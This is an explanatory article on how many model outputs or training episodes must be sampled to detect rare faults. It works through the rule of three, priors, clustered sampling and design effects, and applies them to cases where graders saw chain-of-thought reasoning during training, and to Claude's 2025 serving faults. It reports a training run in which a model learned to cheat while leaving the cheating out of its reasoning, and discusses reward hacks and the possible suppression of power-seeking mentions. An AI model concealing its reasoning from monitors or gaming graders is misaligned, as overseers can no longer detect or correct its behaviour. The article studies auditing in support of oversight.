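# How many model outputs must be read to detect a rare failure

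## The basic calculation for a failure that appears in a fixed share of outputs

A language model is a computer program that replies to text, called the prompt, with text of its own, called the output. The same prompt can produce different outputs because the program usually picks its words partly at random. People who build or run these models read samples of outputs to look for faults, much as factories test samples of light bulbs. Developers can also do this during training, which may last weeks, by sending prompts to saved copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. The number of outputs they need to read depends mostly on how rare the fault is, and they can work it out with a short, long-established calculation.

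Suppose a company is training an assistant that answers questions about cooking, and an unnoticed programming error makes one answer in a hundred stop in mid-sentence. An inspector reads 100 answers from the latest checkpoint and finds nothing wrong. This doesn't rule out the error. Samples of 100 contain one broken answer on average, but some contain two or three, and about 37% contain none.

### From failure rate to sample size

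Call an output affected if the model produced it under the fault, and call the share of affected outputs the failure rate, p. Assume for the moment that the inspector recognises every affected output on sight. One random output then escapes the fault with probability 1 − p. If the outputs are independent of one another, the chance that all n of them escape is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that the inspector finds at least one failure is

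detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For the cooking assistant, p is 0.01. Reading 50 answers gives a 39% chance of detecting the failure, reading 100 gives 63%, and reading 200 gives 87%. Each additional 100 answers reduces the remaining chance of a miss by the same fraction, so the detection probability approaches 100% but never reaches it.

An inspector who wants a detection probability of at least C can turn the formula round. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms of both sides gives

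n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole output. The table lists the results, with the reading time at two minutes an output in brackets.

| Failure rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 (44 minutes) | 29 (58 minutes) | 44 (88 minutes) |
| 1% | 230 (7.7 hours) | 299 (10 hours) | 459 (15 hours) |
| 0.1% | 2,302 (77 hours) | 2,995 (100 hours) | 4,603 (153 hours) |
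| 0.01% | 23,025 (768 hours) | 29,956 (999 hours) | 46,050 (1,535 hours) |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more reading, while a fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much. At 95% confidence, one person can check for a 1% fault in a long day, but checking for a 0.01% fault would take the same person about 25 working weeks. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) mentions unsafe outputs with a probability of around one in a million. Finding one of those with 95% confidence would require reading about three million outputs, or some fifty years of full-time work.

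The same calculation applies in manufacturing and in AI safety testing. According to *Sample size required for no failures*, in the manual for the Python library reliability, a manufacturer must test 2,995 LEDs without a failure to claim 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to safety tests that send a model a fixed set of harmful requests and count the harmful replies. The largest of the eight test sets it reviews has 2,100 prompts, too few to rule out a 0.1% failure rate with 95% confidence. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would show no failures 59% of the time.

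The formula does not include the total number of outputs the model produces. A sample of 299 works as well for a service that answers ten million questions a day as for one that answers a hundred thousand. Rules such as "read 2% of everything" are therefore a poor guide. The International Plant Protection Convention's standard for plant shipments, *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), gives an example in which pests have infested 10% of the units. Inspecting 2% of the units gives a 19% chance of finding the pest in a shipment of 100, but a 99.8% chance in a shipment of 3,000.

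The total number of outputs starts to matter only when the sample is a sizeable part of a fixed set, which the IPPC puts at more than about 5%. If ten of 1,000 stored answers are affected, reading 258 is enough for 95% confidence instead of 299, because each clean answer removed slightly raises the share of affected answers among those left. With 10,000 stored answers and the same 1% affected, the required sample is only five fewer than 299.

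### What a clean sample shows

Usually the inspector finds nothing, and does not know p. The formula still helps, because one can ask which failure rates would make a clean sample surprising. Take the rate at which a clean sample of n outputs would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n random outputs contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The limit is 1% for 299 outputs and 0.1% for 3,000. The approximation is close even in small samples. For 20 outputs it gives 15%, and the exact value is 14%. The same steps give 2.3/n for 90% confidence and 4.6/n for 99%.

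Statisticians usually credit the rule of three to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who made it widely known but probably did not invent it. They set it out for doctors in 1983 in a paper titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also cite a 1981 note by Thomas Louis. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, traces the first discussion in medical literature to 1975 and calls the origin unknown. Some sources require more cases than the rule of three does. Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, asks for about 350 clean cases before ruling out a 1% rate, because he uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%.

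Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The results were compatible with true risks of up to 4 in 1,000 in one series and up to 12 in 100 in another. They thought it premature, perhaps irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on a single series like that.

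Zero counts are now common in reports on AI systems. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite a study in which a model never cheated at grading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its cheating rate is about 0.11%, or one run in 930. The paper's running example is a small model given extra training to write code that compares secret passwords safely. Two thousand runs of the model, before or after that training, typically contain no failure. Both versions then have the same upper limit, 0.15%, and nobody can tell from the samples whether the training helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand runs to separate the two rates by plain counting.

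If none of the n outputs read contains the failure, the sample supports only an upper limit on the failure rate. It cannot show that the failure never occurs, because for any n there is a rate low enough for the sample to miss it. Veterinary scientists face the same problem when they try to certify herds as free of disease. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Unlike a herd, which is finite, a language model can always produce another output, so its outputs cannot all be checked.

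Once a failure appears, the lower end of the range for its rate rises above zero. In *First time seeing a rare event*, Cook calculates that if the first failure comes at the Nth observation, the rate plausibly lies between about 0.1/N and 4.7/N. An inspector who finds the first broken answer at output 299 knows that the fault exists, but can only place its rate between about 0.03% and 1.6%.

### How likely it is that the fault is there

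"95% confidence" that the failure rate is below a limit means that software with a higher rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing every trial, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit. Calculating how probable the fault is requires a prior, which is a probability assigned to the fault before reading any outputs, and Bayes' rule to update it.

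The simplest version has two possibilities. Either the model has a fault with failure rate p, to which the inspector gives prior probability π, or it has no fault at all. A model without the fault always yields a clean sample, while a faulty one yields a clean sample with probability (1 − p)^n. Bayes' rule then gives

probability of the fault after n clean outputs = π(1 − p)^n / [π(1 − p)^n + 1 − π].

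Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a 1% fault exists, and then reads 299 clean outputs. A faulty model would produce them with probability 0.0495. The probability of a fault is now (0.1 × 0.0495) / (0.1 × 0.0495 + 0.9), which is about 0.55%, or about one in 180, down from one in ten.

The probability that the fault is present after 299 clean outputs depends a good deal on the prior. A prior of 50%, perhaps chosen because a similar error slipped into the previous training run, falls to 4.7%, and a prior of 1% falls to 0.05%. The same outputs are only weak evidence against rarer faults. For a fault that appears in 0.1% of outputs, a prior of 10% falls only to 7.6%.

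Software engineers have used this two-part reasoning for years. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) calculate the chance that a program fails on its next run by multiplying the probability that it is faulty by the chance that a faulty program fails. In the cooking example, the chance that the next answer fails is 0.55% × 1%, or about one in 18,000. The rule of three, applied to the same 299 outputs, gives an upper limit of one in 100 on the failure rate, which is a different quantity, so the two results don't conflict. If the assistant answers a million questions a day, the first figure implies an average of 55 broken answers a day. But it is very likely that there will be none, and there is a small chance that there will be 10,000 every day, so a company worried about that outcome should not take much comfort from the average.

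Winkler and colleagues argue that people use the upper limit too readily because it seems cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial blood-screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gives a chance of under 2% that she had the disorder. Using their best estimate of that rate, based partly on what medical experts told them about the test, gives about 5%. The upper limit understated the danger to the child, because a high false-positive rate makes a positive result easier to dismiss. An inspector deciding whether an odd-looking output is a real fault or a false alarm could make the same mistake.

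Somebody has to choose the prior, and the choice matters a lot when the count is zero. Winkler and colleagues took a textbook case in which none of 167 patients had reacted badly to a new drug, and tried several priors meant to express no opinion about the risk. The resulting 95% limits ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. They conclude that the prior should reflect what is already known, and with one based on the risk of an older drug, their limit was 0.11%. For a language model, there may be no comparable earlier evidence. It then seems safest to report the zero count and its upper limit, and to show the calculation for more than one prior.

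The strength of the evidence also depends on which alternative the inspector compares with a given failure rate. Kaur uses half that rate, which is more realistic than "no fault" for behaviour that no developer has eliminated entirely. Clean outputs are weaker evidence in this comparison. When the given rate is 1%, 230 clean outputs shift the odds tenfold towards "no fault", but it takes 458 to shift them tenfold towards "half the rate". A single failure rules out "no fault", but one failure in 520 outputs still favours a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%, because at 1% the inspector should have seen about five.

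### Readers who overlook failures

So far the inspector has recognised every affected output. Real readers skim and get tired, and some affected outputs show no visible sign of the fault. The recognition rate, s, is the chance that a reader who is shown an affected output recognises it as faulty. For a random output to lead to a recognised failure, it must be affected, with probability p, and the reader must recognise it, with probability s. The product ps therefore takes the place of p throughout:

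detection probability = 1 − (1 − ps)^n.

The IPPC includes the same factor in its sampling tables as "efficacy of detection", and warns inspectors not to assume that it is 100%. To detect a 1% infestation with 95% confidence, the required sample is 299 units at full efficacy, 373 at 80%, 598 at 50% and 2,995 at 10%. A reader who catches one in ten affected outputs therefore needs the same sample size for a 1% fault as a perfect reader needs for a 0.1% fault.

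When a reader finds no failures, the same correction raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 3/(ns). If a reader who recognizes 50% of failures finds none in 299 outputs, this rules out rates above 2%, not 1%. In the Bayesian example, the 10% prior falls to about 2.4% instead of 0.55%. Published zero counts rarely come with a value for s, and applying the plain rule of three to them assumes that s is 1.

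### Three assumptions behind the formula

The formula holds only if the reader draws outputs independently and at random from all the outputs of interest, and can recognise a failure when they see one.

Random sampling is easy to get wrong without noticing. If the cooking assistant breaks off only when it answers in Portuguese, and the inspector reads only English answers, the detection probability is zero for any n. Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known safety tests with about 9,000 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. They may still resemble real attacks, as Kaur notes, but a clean result on them is weak evidence about ordinary use.

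It can also be sensible to sample selectively instead of at random. Suppose an error breaks 10% of Portuguese answers, and Portuguese makes up 1% of traffic. The overall failure rate is then 0.1%, so an inspector who samples at random needs 2,995 answers. An inspector who suspects Portuguese and samples only Portuguese answers needs 29. The IPPC allows this kind of targeted inspection when the only aim is to find a pest, but notes that it supports no probability statement about the rest of the shipment. Likewise, 29 clean Portuguese answers would put a limit on the failure rate in Portuguese but not in any other language.

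Outputs are not independent when they come in groups that tend to fail together, such as several answers to one prompt. In that case, 300 outputs from 30 prompts may provide little more information than 30 independent outputs.

The value of s doesn't show why readers miss a failure, which affects how much reading more outputs helps. If s is 50% because a reader has an even chance of noticing the failure in each affected output, reading twice as many outputs makes up for the misses. But s could also be 50% because half of all readers know this kind of error is possible and always spot it, while the other half take it for normal behaviour. One randomly chosen reader then has at most a 50% chance of finding the failure, whether they read 598 outputs or 598,000. A second, independently chosen reader raises the maximum to 75%. For a failure nobody has seen before, the second situation seems at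 least as likely as the first, and in that case adding readers helps more than adding outputs.

### Failures and shifts

Everything above concerns failures that a single output can reveal, such as an answer that stops in mid-sentence. A shift is a change in how often a feature appears, or in average quality, that no single output can prove. Suppose training has made the assistant recommend butter somewhat more often than it used to. Each recipe with butter is still a good recipe, so no reader could identify one as faulty. This means s is zero, and the formula gives a detection probability of zero. To detect the shift, the inspector has to compare outputs with those of an earlier checkpoint or with a known normal frequency.

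Comparing models generally takes far more reading. By Kaur's calculation, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to put a 95% upper limit of 1% on one model's failure rate. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1% takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. The two kinds of fault can overlap. A change that makes answers slightly worse on average may occasionally produce a blunder that anyone would recognise, and an inspector can look for such blunders as ordinary failures, with their own p, which is probably very small.

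## Reasoning shown to graders by mistake at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported the same kind of training mistake. For some tasks, the program that scored the model's work could see the model's reasoning, which the company had meant to hide from it. Both companies' figures for the share of training affected are public, so the formula from the previous section gives the number of samples that would have exposed each mistake. The choice of what to sample matters even more than the number of samples, because the mistake may not show in anything the model writes.

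### Why developers hide the reasoning

Many current models write out their working before they answer. Developers call this text the chain of thought (CoT), or the model's reasoning. It helps models solve harder problems, and according to Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), it has also helped safety researchers, who can read it to check on the model. Reading the reasoning can raise the recognition rate. A model that cheats on a programming task, for example, may hand in code that looks fine but mention the trick in its reasoning. In a test described in OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o looked for cheating by a more advanced model on coding tasks, and it did much better when it could read that model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

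The reasoning is useful as evidence only if training has not taught the model to leave things out of it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each scored attempt is called an episode. The task and the software around it, such as a simulated desktop and the scoring code, make up an environment, which can supply many episodes. The grader may be ordinary code or another language model. If the grader is given the reasoning and lowers the score when it mentions a trick, the model can score better by not using the trick, or by using it without mentioning it.

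Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model's rate of mentioning cheating stayed about the same.

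Developers have some reason to protect the chain of thought they can still read. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, partly because better base models can do more without writing out their steps.

### The two errors at Anthropic

In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model and its tests. The paragraph clarified that the company had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports an exception. A technical error let the reasoning influence the score in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. In all of these episodes a simulated user asked for a long report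 on a subject open to misuse, and a disproportionate number of them occurred late in training.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed a much larger error. The code that calculates scores could see the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though the update gives no separate share for either. The February card mentions only the smaller error, so Anthropic had probably not yet found the larger one when it released Opus 4.6.

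Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The effect probably depends on the type of grader. Code that only checks whether a spreadsheet holds the right total would give the same score with or without the reasoning. But in some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which score text by how much people are expected to like it, and an unattractive thought could well change their scores.

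### Whether 100 samples would have been enough

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have found the larger error. With a failure rate of 8%, the chance that none of 100 independent samples contains a failure is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. Thirty-six samples are enough for a 95% chance of detection, and reading them at two minutes each takes 72 minutes.

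The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 100 episodes would have a 1% chance of including an affected one, and a 95% chance would require 29,956 episodes. Redwood Research also says that this error would have been harder to spot through an audit.

The claim about 100 samples holds only if the auditor reads the exact input that the grader received and knows that the reasoning should not be in it. The model writes its reasoning in every episode, whether or not the grader receives it, so a transcript of an affected episode can look exactly like a transcript of a normal one. Someone who reads only transcripts therefore has a recognition rate of zero, and reading more of them would not help.

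At the time, Anthropic was running automated monitors on its training episodes to look for reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. When Anthropic tested the monitors on a varied set of known reward hacks, they flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough to rate as a severe issue. That is a good result for that purpose, but a monitor that looks for bad behaviour would not be expected to flag a well-behaved episode whose reasoning was shown to the grader.

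The second condition is that the auditor knows graders should not see the reasoning. An auditor who knows this but skims, and so notices only half of the affected inputs, still has a 98% chance of finding the error in 100 samples. One who notices a tenth of them has a 55% chance. But an auditor who hasn't been told the rule may take the reasoning for a normal part of the input every time, and then more samples won't help. Redwood Research suspects that this kind of miscommunication may have contributed to the error. Graders had also seen the reasoning earlier, with Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to prevent this.

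A company may have no representative sample of episodes to audit until it has trained a production model with a set of environments. An audit might therefore have come too late for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but still have prevented the error in Mythos Preview's training. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models would have taken a few person-hours, which fits the reading times above. It also estimates that setting up a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

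### Ten episodes from each of ten environments

Redwood Research describes the larger error as affecting 8% of environments, whereas Anthropic's figure is 8% of episodes. The two measures would differ if some environments supplied more episodes than others. The distinction matters a great deal to an auditor who draws episodes in batches, but not to one who draws each episode independently from the whole training run, since each draw then has an 8% chance of being affected however the affected episodes are clustered.

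Redwood Research explicitly speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. An auditor in such a company might well ask ten groups for ten episodes each, with each group drawing its episodes from a single environment. Suppose the mistake affects every episode in 8% of environments and none in the rest. After the auditor reads one episode from an environment, the other nine add no information. The 100 reads are therefore equivalent to ten, and the probability that they miss the mistake is 0.92^10, or 43%.

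The table gives the chance of missing the fault for other ways of dividing 100 reads. In the last column, the fault is less concentrated. It affects half of the episodes in 16% of environments, which is still 8% of all episodes.

| Sample of 100 episodes | Miss, if the fault fills 8% of environments | Miss, if it affects half the episodes in 16% of environments |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of 100 environments | 0.02% | 0.02% |
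| Two from each of 50 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Five from each of 20 | 19% | 3.4% |
| Ten from each of ten | 43% | 18% |
| 100 from a single environment | 92% | 84% |

One episode per environment gives the lowest chance of a miss in both columns, and this holds for any pattern of faults. To prove this, let P be the share of affected episodes in an environment that the auditor picks at random. P varies between environments, and its average is the overall failure rate p. If environments differ in size, the auditor picks each with probability proportional to its size, which keeps the average at p. Within an environment, the auditor draws episodes independently.

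Start with two reads. If they come from two different environments, both miss with probability (1 − p)^2. If they come from the same environment, both miss with probability (1 − P)^2, which has to be averaged over the environments the auditor might have picked. Writing E for that average,

E[(1 − P)^2] = (1 − p)^2 + Var(P),

where Var(P) is the variance of P. Taking both reads from one environment therefore raises the chance of a miss by exactly the variance of the failure rate between environments. The cost is zero only if all environments have the same failure rate.

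For m reads from one environment, the chance that all miss is E[(1 − P)^m]. The curve x^m bends upwards between 0 and 1 when m is at least 2, and for a curve that bends upwards the average of the values is never below the value at the average. This is Jensen's inequality, and here it gives

E[(1 − P)^m] ≥ (1 − p)^m.

Now let the auditor divide n reads among k independently chosen environments, taking m₁ from the first, m₂ from the second and so on. The chance that every read misses is the product of the separate chances, so

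E[(1 − P)^m₁] × … × E[(1 − P)^mₖ] ≥ (1 − p)^(m₁ + … + mₖ) = (1 − p)^n.

The right-hand side is the chance of a miss with one read from each of n environments, so no other division of the n reads gives a lower chance of a miss. If the auditor instead picks distinct environments from a short list of equally large ones, the same conclusion follows from Muirhead's inequality. A reader who recognises only a share s of affected episodes can replace P with sP throughout.

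The same argument applies to prompts. Someone with time to read 300 chatbot answers should read one answer to each of 300 prompts rather than ten answers to each of 30. However, the argument ignores how long each read takes. If opening a new environment takes an hour and reading another episode from the same one takes two minutes, a few repeats may be worth reading, unless the fault appears in every episode of an affected environment, in which case repeats don't help detect it.

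### The design effect

Survey statisticians use one number, the design effect, to summarise how much precision is lost when samples are grouped. Each episode scores 1 if it is affected and 0 if not, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two episodes from the same environment. It is 0 if the environment makes no difference, and 1 if the episodes in each environment are either all affected or all clean. In the proof's notation, ρ = Var(P) / (p(1 − p)).

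The formula comes from adding up variances. A single score has variance p(1 − p), so m independent scores have a total with variance m × p(1 − p). When the m scores come from one environment, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes a further ρ × p(1 − p), and the variance of the total becomes

m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of reads by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent reads that would estimate the failure rate equally well. For ten episodes from each of ten environments and ρ = 1, the design effect is 10 and the effective sample size is 10, as in the 43% example. In the last column of the table, ρ is about 0.46, so the design effect for batches of ten is 5.1 and the effective sample size is about 20. Putting 20 reads into the basic formula gives a 19% chance of a miss, close to the exact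 18%. The two figures differ because the design effect describes how precisely a sample estimates a rate, which is not quite the same as its chance of containing no failure.

A sample with no failures is also weaker evidence when several answers come from the same prompt. For 300 independent answers with no failures, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1%. If the 300 answers are instead ten to each of 30 prompts, with ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 158 and the limit is about 1.9%. The limit rises to about 5.5% with ρ = 0.5 and about 9% with ρ = 0.9.

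The inspector cannot estimate ρ from a clean sample, because the scores are all zero and so don't vary. Instead, the inspector has to choose a value based on how the fault would arise. If a line of code in an environment passes the reasoning to the grader, it presumably does so in every episode, which puts ρ near 1. If the fault occurs at random, like an occasional hardware error, ρ could be close to 0. Assuming a high value is the cautious choice, and an inspector who reads only one episode per environment doesn't need a value for ρ.

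### Spreading reads over tasks and over time

In simple random sampling, chance determines which kinds of task the auditor sees. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the episodes into categories, called strata, and reads a set number from each. If those numbers are proportional to the sizes of the strata, a miss is never more likely than under simple random sampling. The chance of a miss is the product of the terms (1 − pₕ)^nₕ, where pₕ is the failure rate in stratum h and nₕ is the number of reads there. Because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, this product is at most (1 − p)^n, the chance of a miss under simple random sampling, and is smaller whenever the failure rates differ between strata.

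The gain can be large for a fault like Anthropic's, which stayed within a few kinds of task. If a training run has 25 equally large kinds of task and a fault fills two of them, again 8% of episodes, one read from each kind is certain to find it, whereas 25 reads drawn at random from the whole run miss it 12% of the time. Anthropic has not published how many kinds of task it uses, and a real fault may not fill a whole category. Only a small set of the science and mathematics environments was faulty, so one read from that category could easily have come from an unaffected environment.

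Sampling each environment separately removes this problem. Reading one grader input from each environment will find any fault that affects every episode in an environment, even if that environment supplies only one episode in a million. This seems the obvious method for finding errors in environment code, provided there is a complete list of environments.

Anthropic's smaller error affected one kind of request and occurred mostly late in training, and either fact could have guided a search. An auditor could not have guessed the kind of request in advance, except by happening to make it a category, but late training is easier to single out. Redwood Research suggests directing some audits at especially influential parts of training, such as the end, where even a few episodes might affect the finished model's behaviour. Suppose a fault affects 0.01% of all episodes, and all the affected ones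 fall in the last 5% of training. The failure rate there is 0.2%, so 95% detection takes 1,497 reads instead of 29,956, or about 50 hours of reading instead of 1,000.

How much an auditor loses by reading extra outputs from late in the run depends on where else faults might be. Taking half the sample from the final 5% of the run doesn't make an evenly spread fault harder to detect, because every part of the run is equally likely to show it. But if the fault ends before the final 5%, that half of the sample can't detect it. A fault found only at the end has also had the whole run to do damage, and how much that matters depends on the spacing of checkpoints.

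### Automated checks and OpenAI's case

At failure rates near 0.01%, the checking has to be automated. Redwood Research proposes taking random episodes, altering only the reasoning in each, and running the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader must be using the reasoning. For a 0.01% fault, testing 30,000 episodes gives a 95% chance of detection if every affected episode shows a change. Some won't, because a grader can receive the reasoning and still give the same score. If only one affected episode in ten shows a change, about 300,000 tests are needed. Searching the grader's stored inputs for the text of the reasoning would avoid this weakness, as long as the company keeps exact copies of those inputs.

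OpenAI found its own error by building an automated system to detect graders with access to the reasoning and running it over past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (RL is reinforcement learning). One of the affected models was GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which a grader that could see the reasoning had scored 1.5% of episodes. Redwood's simple audit, in which people read random samples of the grader's inputs, could also have found this error, with a probability of 78% from 100 samples and 95% from 199.

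Establishing whether the error changed the model is much harder. As evidence that it had not, OpenAI reported that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that a general measure of how well the model's reasoning reveals its behaviour stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no difference on that measure. Redwood Research's reviewer wrote that this removed about 80% of the extra concern that the error had raised about releasing the models, which seems fair.

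The remaining concern is that the reasoning had effects too small for those tests to detect. Graders shown the reasoning agreed with graders not shown it about as often as two graders without it agreed when their instructions differed slightly. If slightly different instructions change, say, 3% of scores, a 1% change due to the reasoning could go unnoticed. No single score could prove such a shift. Over a very large training run, even this weak pressure might affect what the model learns.

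Redwood Research describes a hypothetical case in which the model's reasoning mentioned a wish to gain power in 0.1% of the episodes scored by the faulty grader, and the grader marked it down each time. Such episodes would make up 0.1% of 1.5%, or 0.0015%, of all episodes, which is about one in 67,000. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Someone reading episodes at random would need to read about 200,000, more than three years of full-time work, to have a 95% chance of finding one. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the error had suppressed mentions of this or similarly worrying things.

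Most of those 200,000 reads would go to episodes that the faulty grader never scored. OpenAI's scan should be able to produce a list of the episodes it did score. For those, the relevant failure rate is 0.1%, and 2,995 reads are enough. If the model mentioned such wishes in 0.1% of all its episodes, regardless of the grader, 2,995 reads would be enough even without the list. The reviewer thought it plausible that OpenAI's staff or automated monitors had already read enough episodes to notice this.

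All these figures assume a constant failure rate, but in the hypothetical case the rate would fall. Each low score would make the model less likely to mention the wish again, so episodes that mention it would become rarer as training went on. The best episodes to read would be the first ones the faulty grader scored. Sampling more of late training would have helped with Anthropic's smaller error, but it would be a mistake here. By the end of training there might be no mentions left to find, and a clean sample from the finished model would not show whether the model had lost the wish or had only stopped mentioning it.

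## The Claude serving faults of August and September 2025

A correctly trained model can still give bad answers if the software that runs it is faulty. This happened to Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. The three faults were in serving, which means passing each user's request to a computer that runs the model and turning the model's calculations into text. The models themselves did not change. Anthropic has published how often one of the faults occurred, which is enough to calculate how many answers someone would have had to read to find it. But many of the affected answers probably looked normal, so the true number is much larger than the basic formula gives.

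### Three overlapping faults

The longest-lasting fault was a routing error. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers on 5 August. Anthropic had set up those servers for a forthcoming option that let the model take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Users got worse answers, but nothing in the answers pointed to the cause. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the correction did not reach every platform until 18 September.

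On 25 August Anthropic also installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one at random according to those probabilities. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English may have seen the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of the answer, and others got Chinese characters or code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

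In the same week, an update to the code that picks tokens exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The method should have made mistakes only among very unlikely tokens, but under some conditions, such as when certain numbers of requests were processed together, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug, and Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround in the update because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug affected Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic thinks it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

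Losing the most likely token does not always spoil an answer. A sentence may work equally well with "big" or "large", but the answer to two plus two has to be "4". The same prompt could also work in one request and fail in the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on. A good answer on a rerun was therefore weak evidence that the bug was absent. If a prompt fails one time in five, three reruns will all succeed 51% of the time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the update there as a precaution.

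### Sample sizes for the routing error

Anthropic gave rates only for the routing error. The table uses these rates to show how many random Sonnet 4 answers someone must read for a 95% chance of finding the error. The reading times in brackets assume two minutes an answer. The last column assumes that only one misrouted answer in ten looks wrong.

| Where and when | Misrouted requests | If every misrouted answer looks wrong | If one in ten does |
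|---|---|---|---|
| All platforms, at first | 0.8% | 373 (12 hours) | 3,744 (125 hours) |
| All platforms, worst hour | 16% | 18 (36 minutes) | 186 (6 hours) |
| Amazon Bedrock, peak | 0.18% | 1,663 (55 hours) | 16,642 (555 hours) |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | over 748,000 (12 years) | over 7.4 million (120 years) |

Amazon Bedrock and Vertex AI are cloud services through which other companies offer Claude to their customers. Someone who read only answers from Vertex AI would almost certainly have concluded that Sonnet 4 was working normally.

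The figures in the third column are too low because a misrouted request still went to a capable model, and many requests are easy. Either kind of server would probably give the right answer to a question about the boiling point of water. Even when an answer was worse, the reader had no better one to compare it with. Anthropic has not said how many misrouted answers were visibly bad, so one in ten is only an illustration, but some correction of this kind is clearly necessary. It is separate from the correction for careless readers, who overlook visible mistakes, because in this illustration nine out of ten affected answers contain no mistake for even a careful reader to find.

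Even 3,744 answers would not be enough in practice, because Claude also makes mistakes on the right servers. Suppose that 2% of normal answers and 12% of misrouted ones look wrong. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the share of answers that look wrong rises from 2% to 2.08%. A reader of 3,744 answers would find about 78 that look wrong, but the routing error would account for only three of them, and the reader could not tell those three from the other 75.

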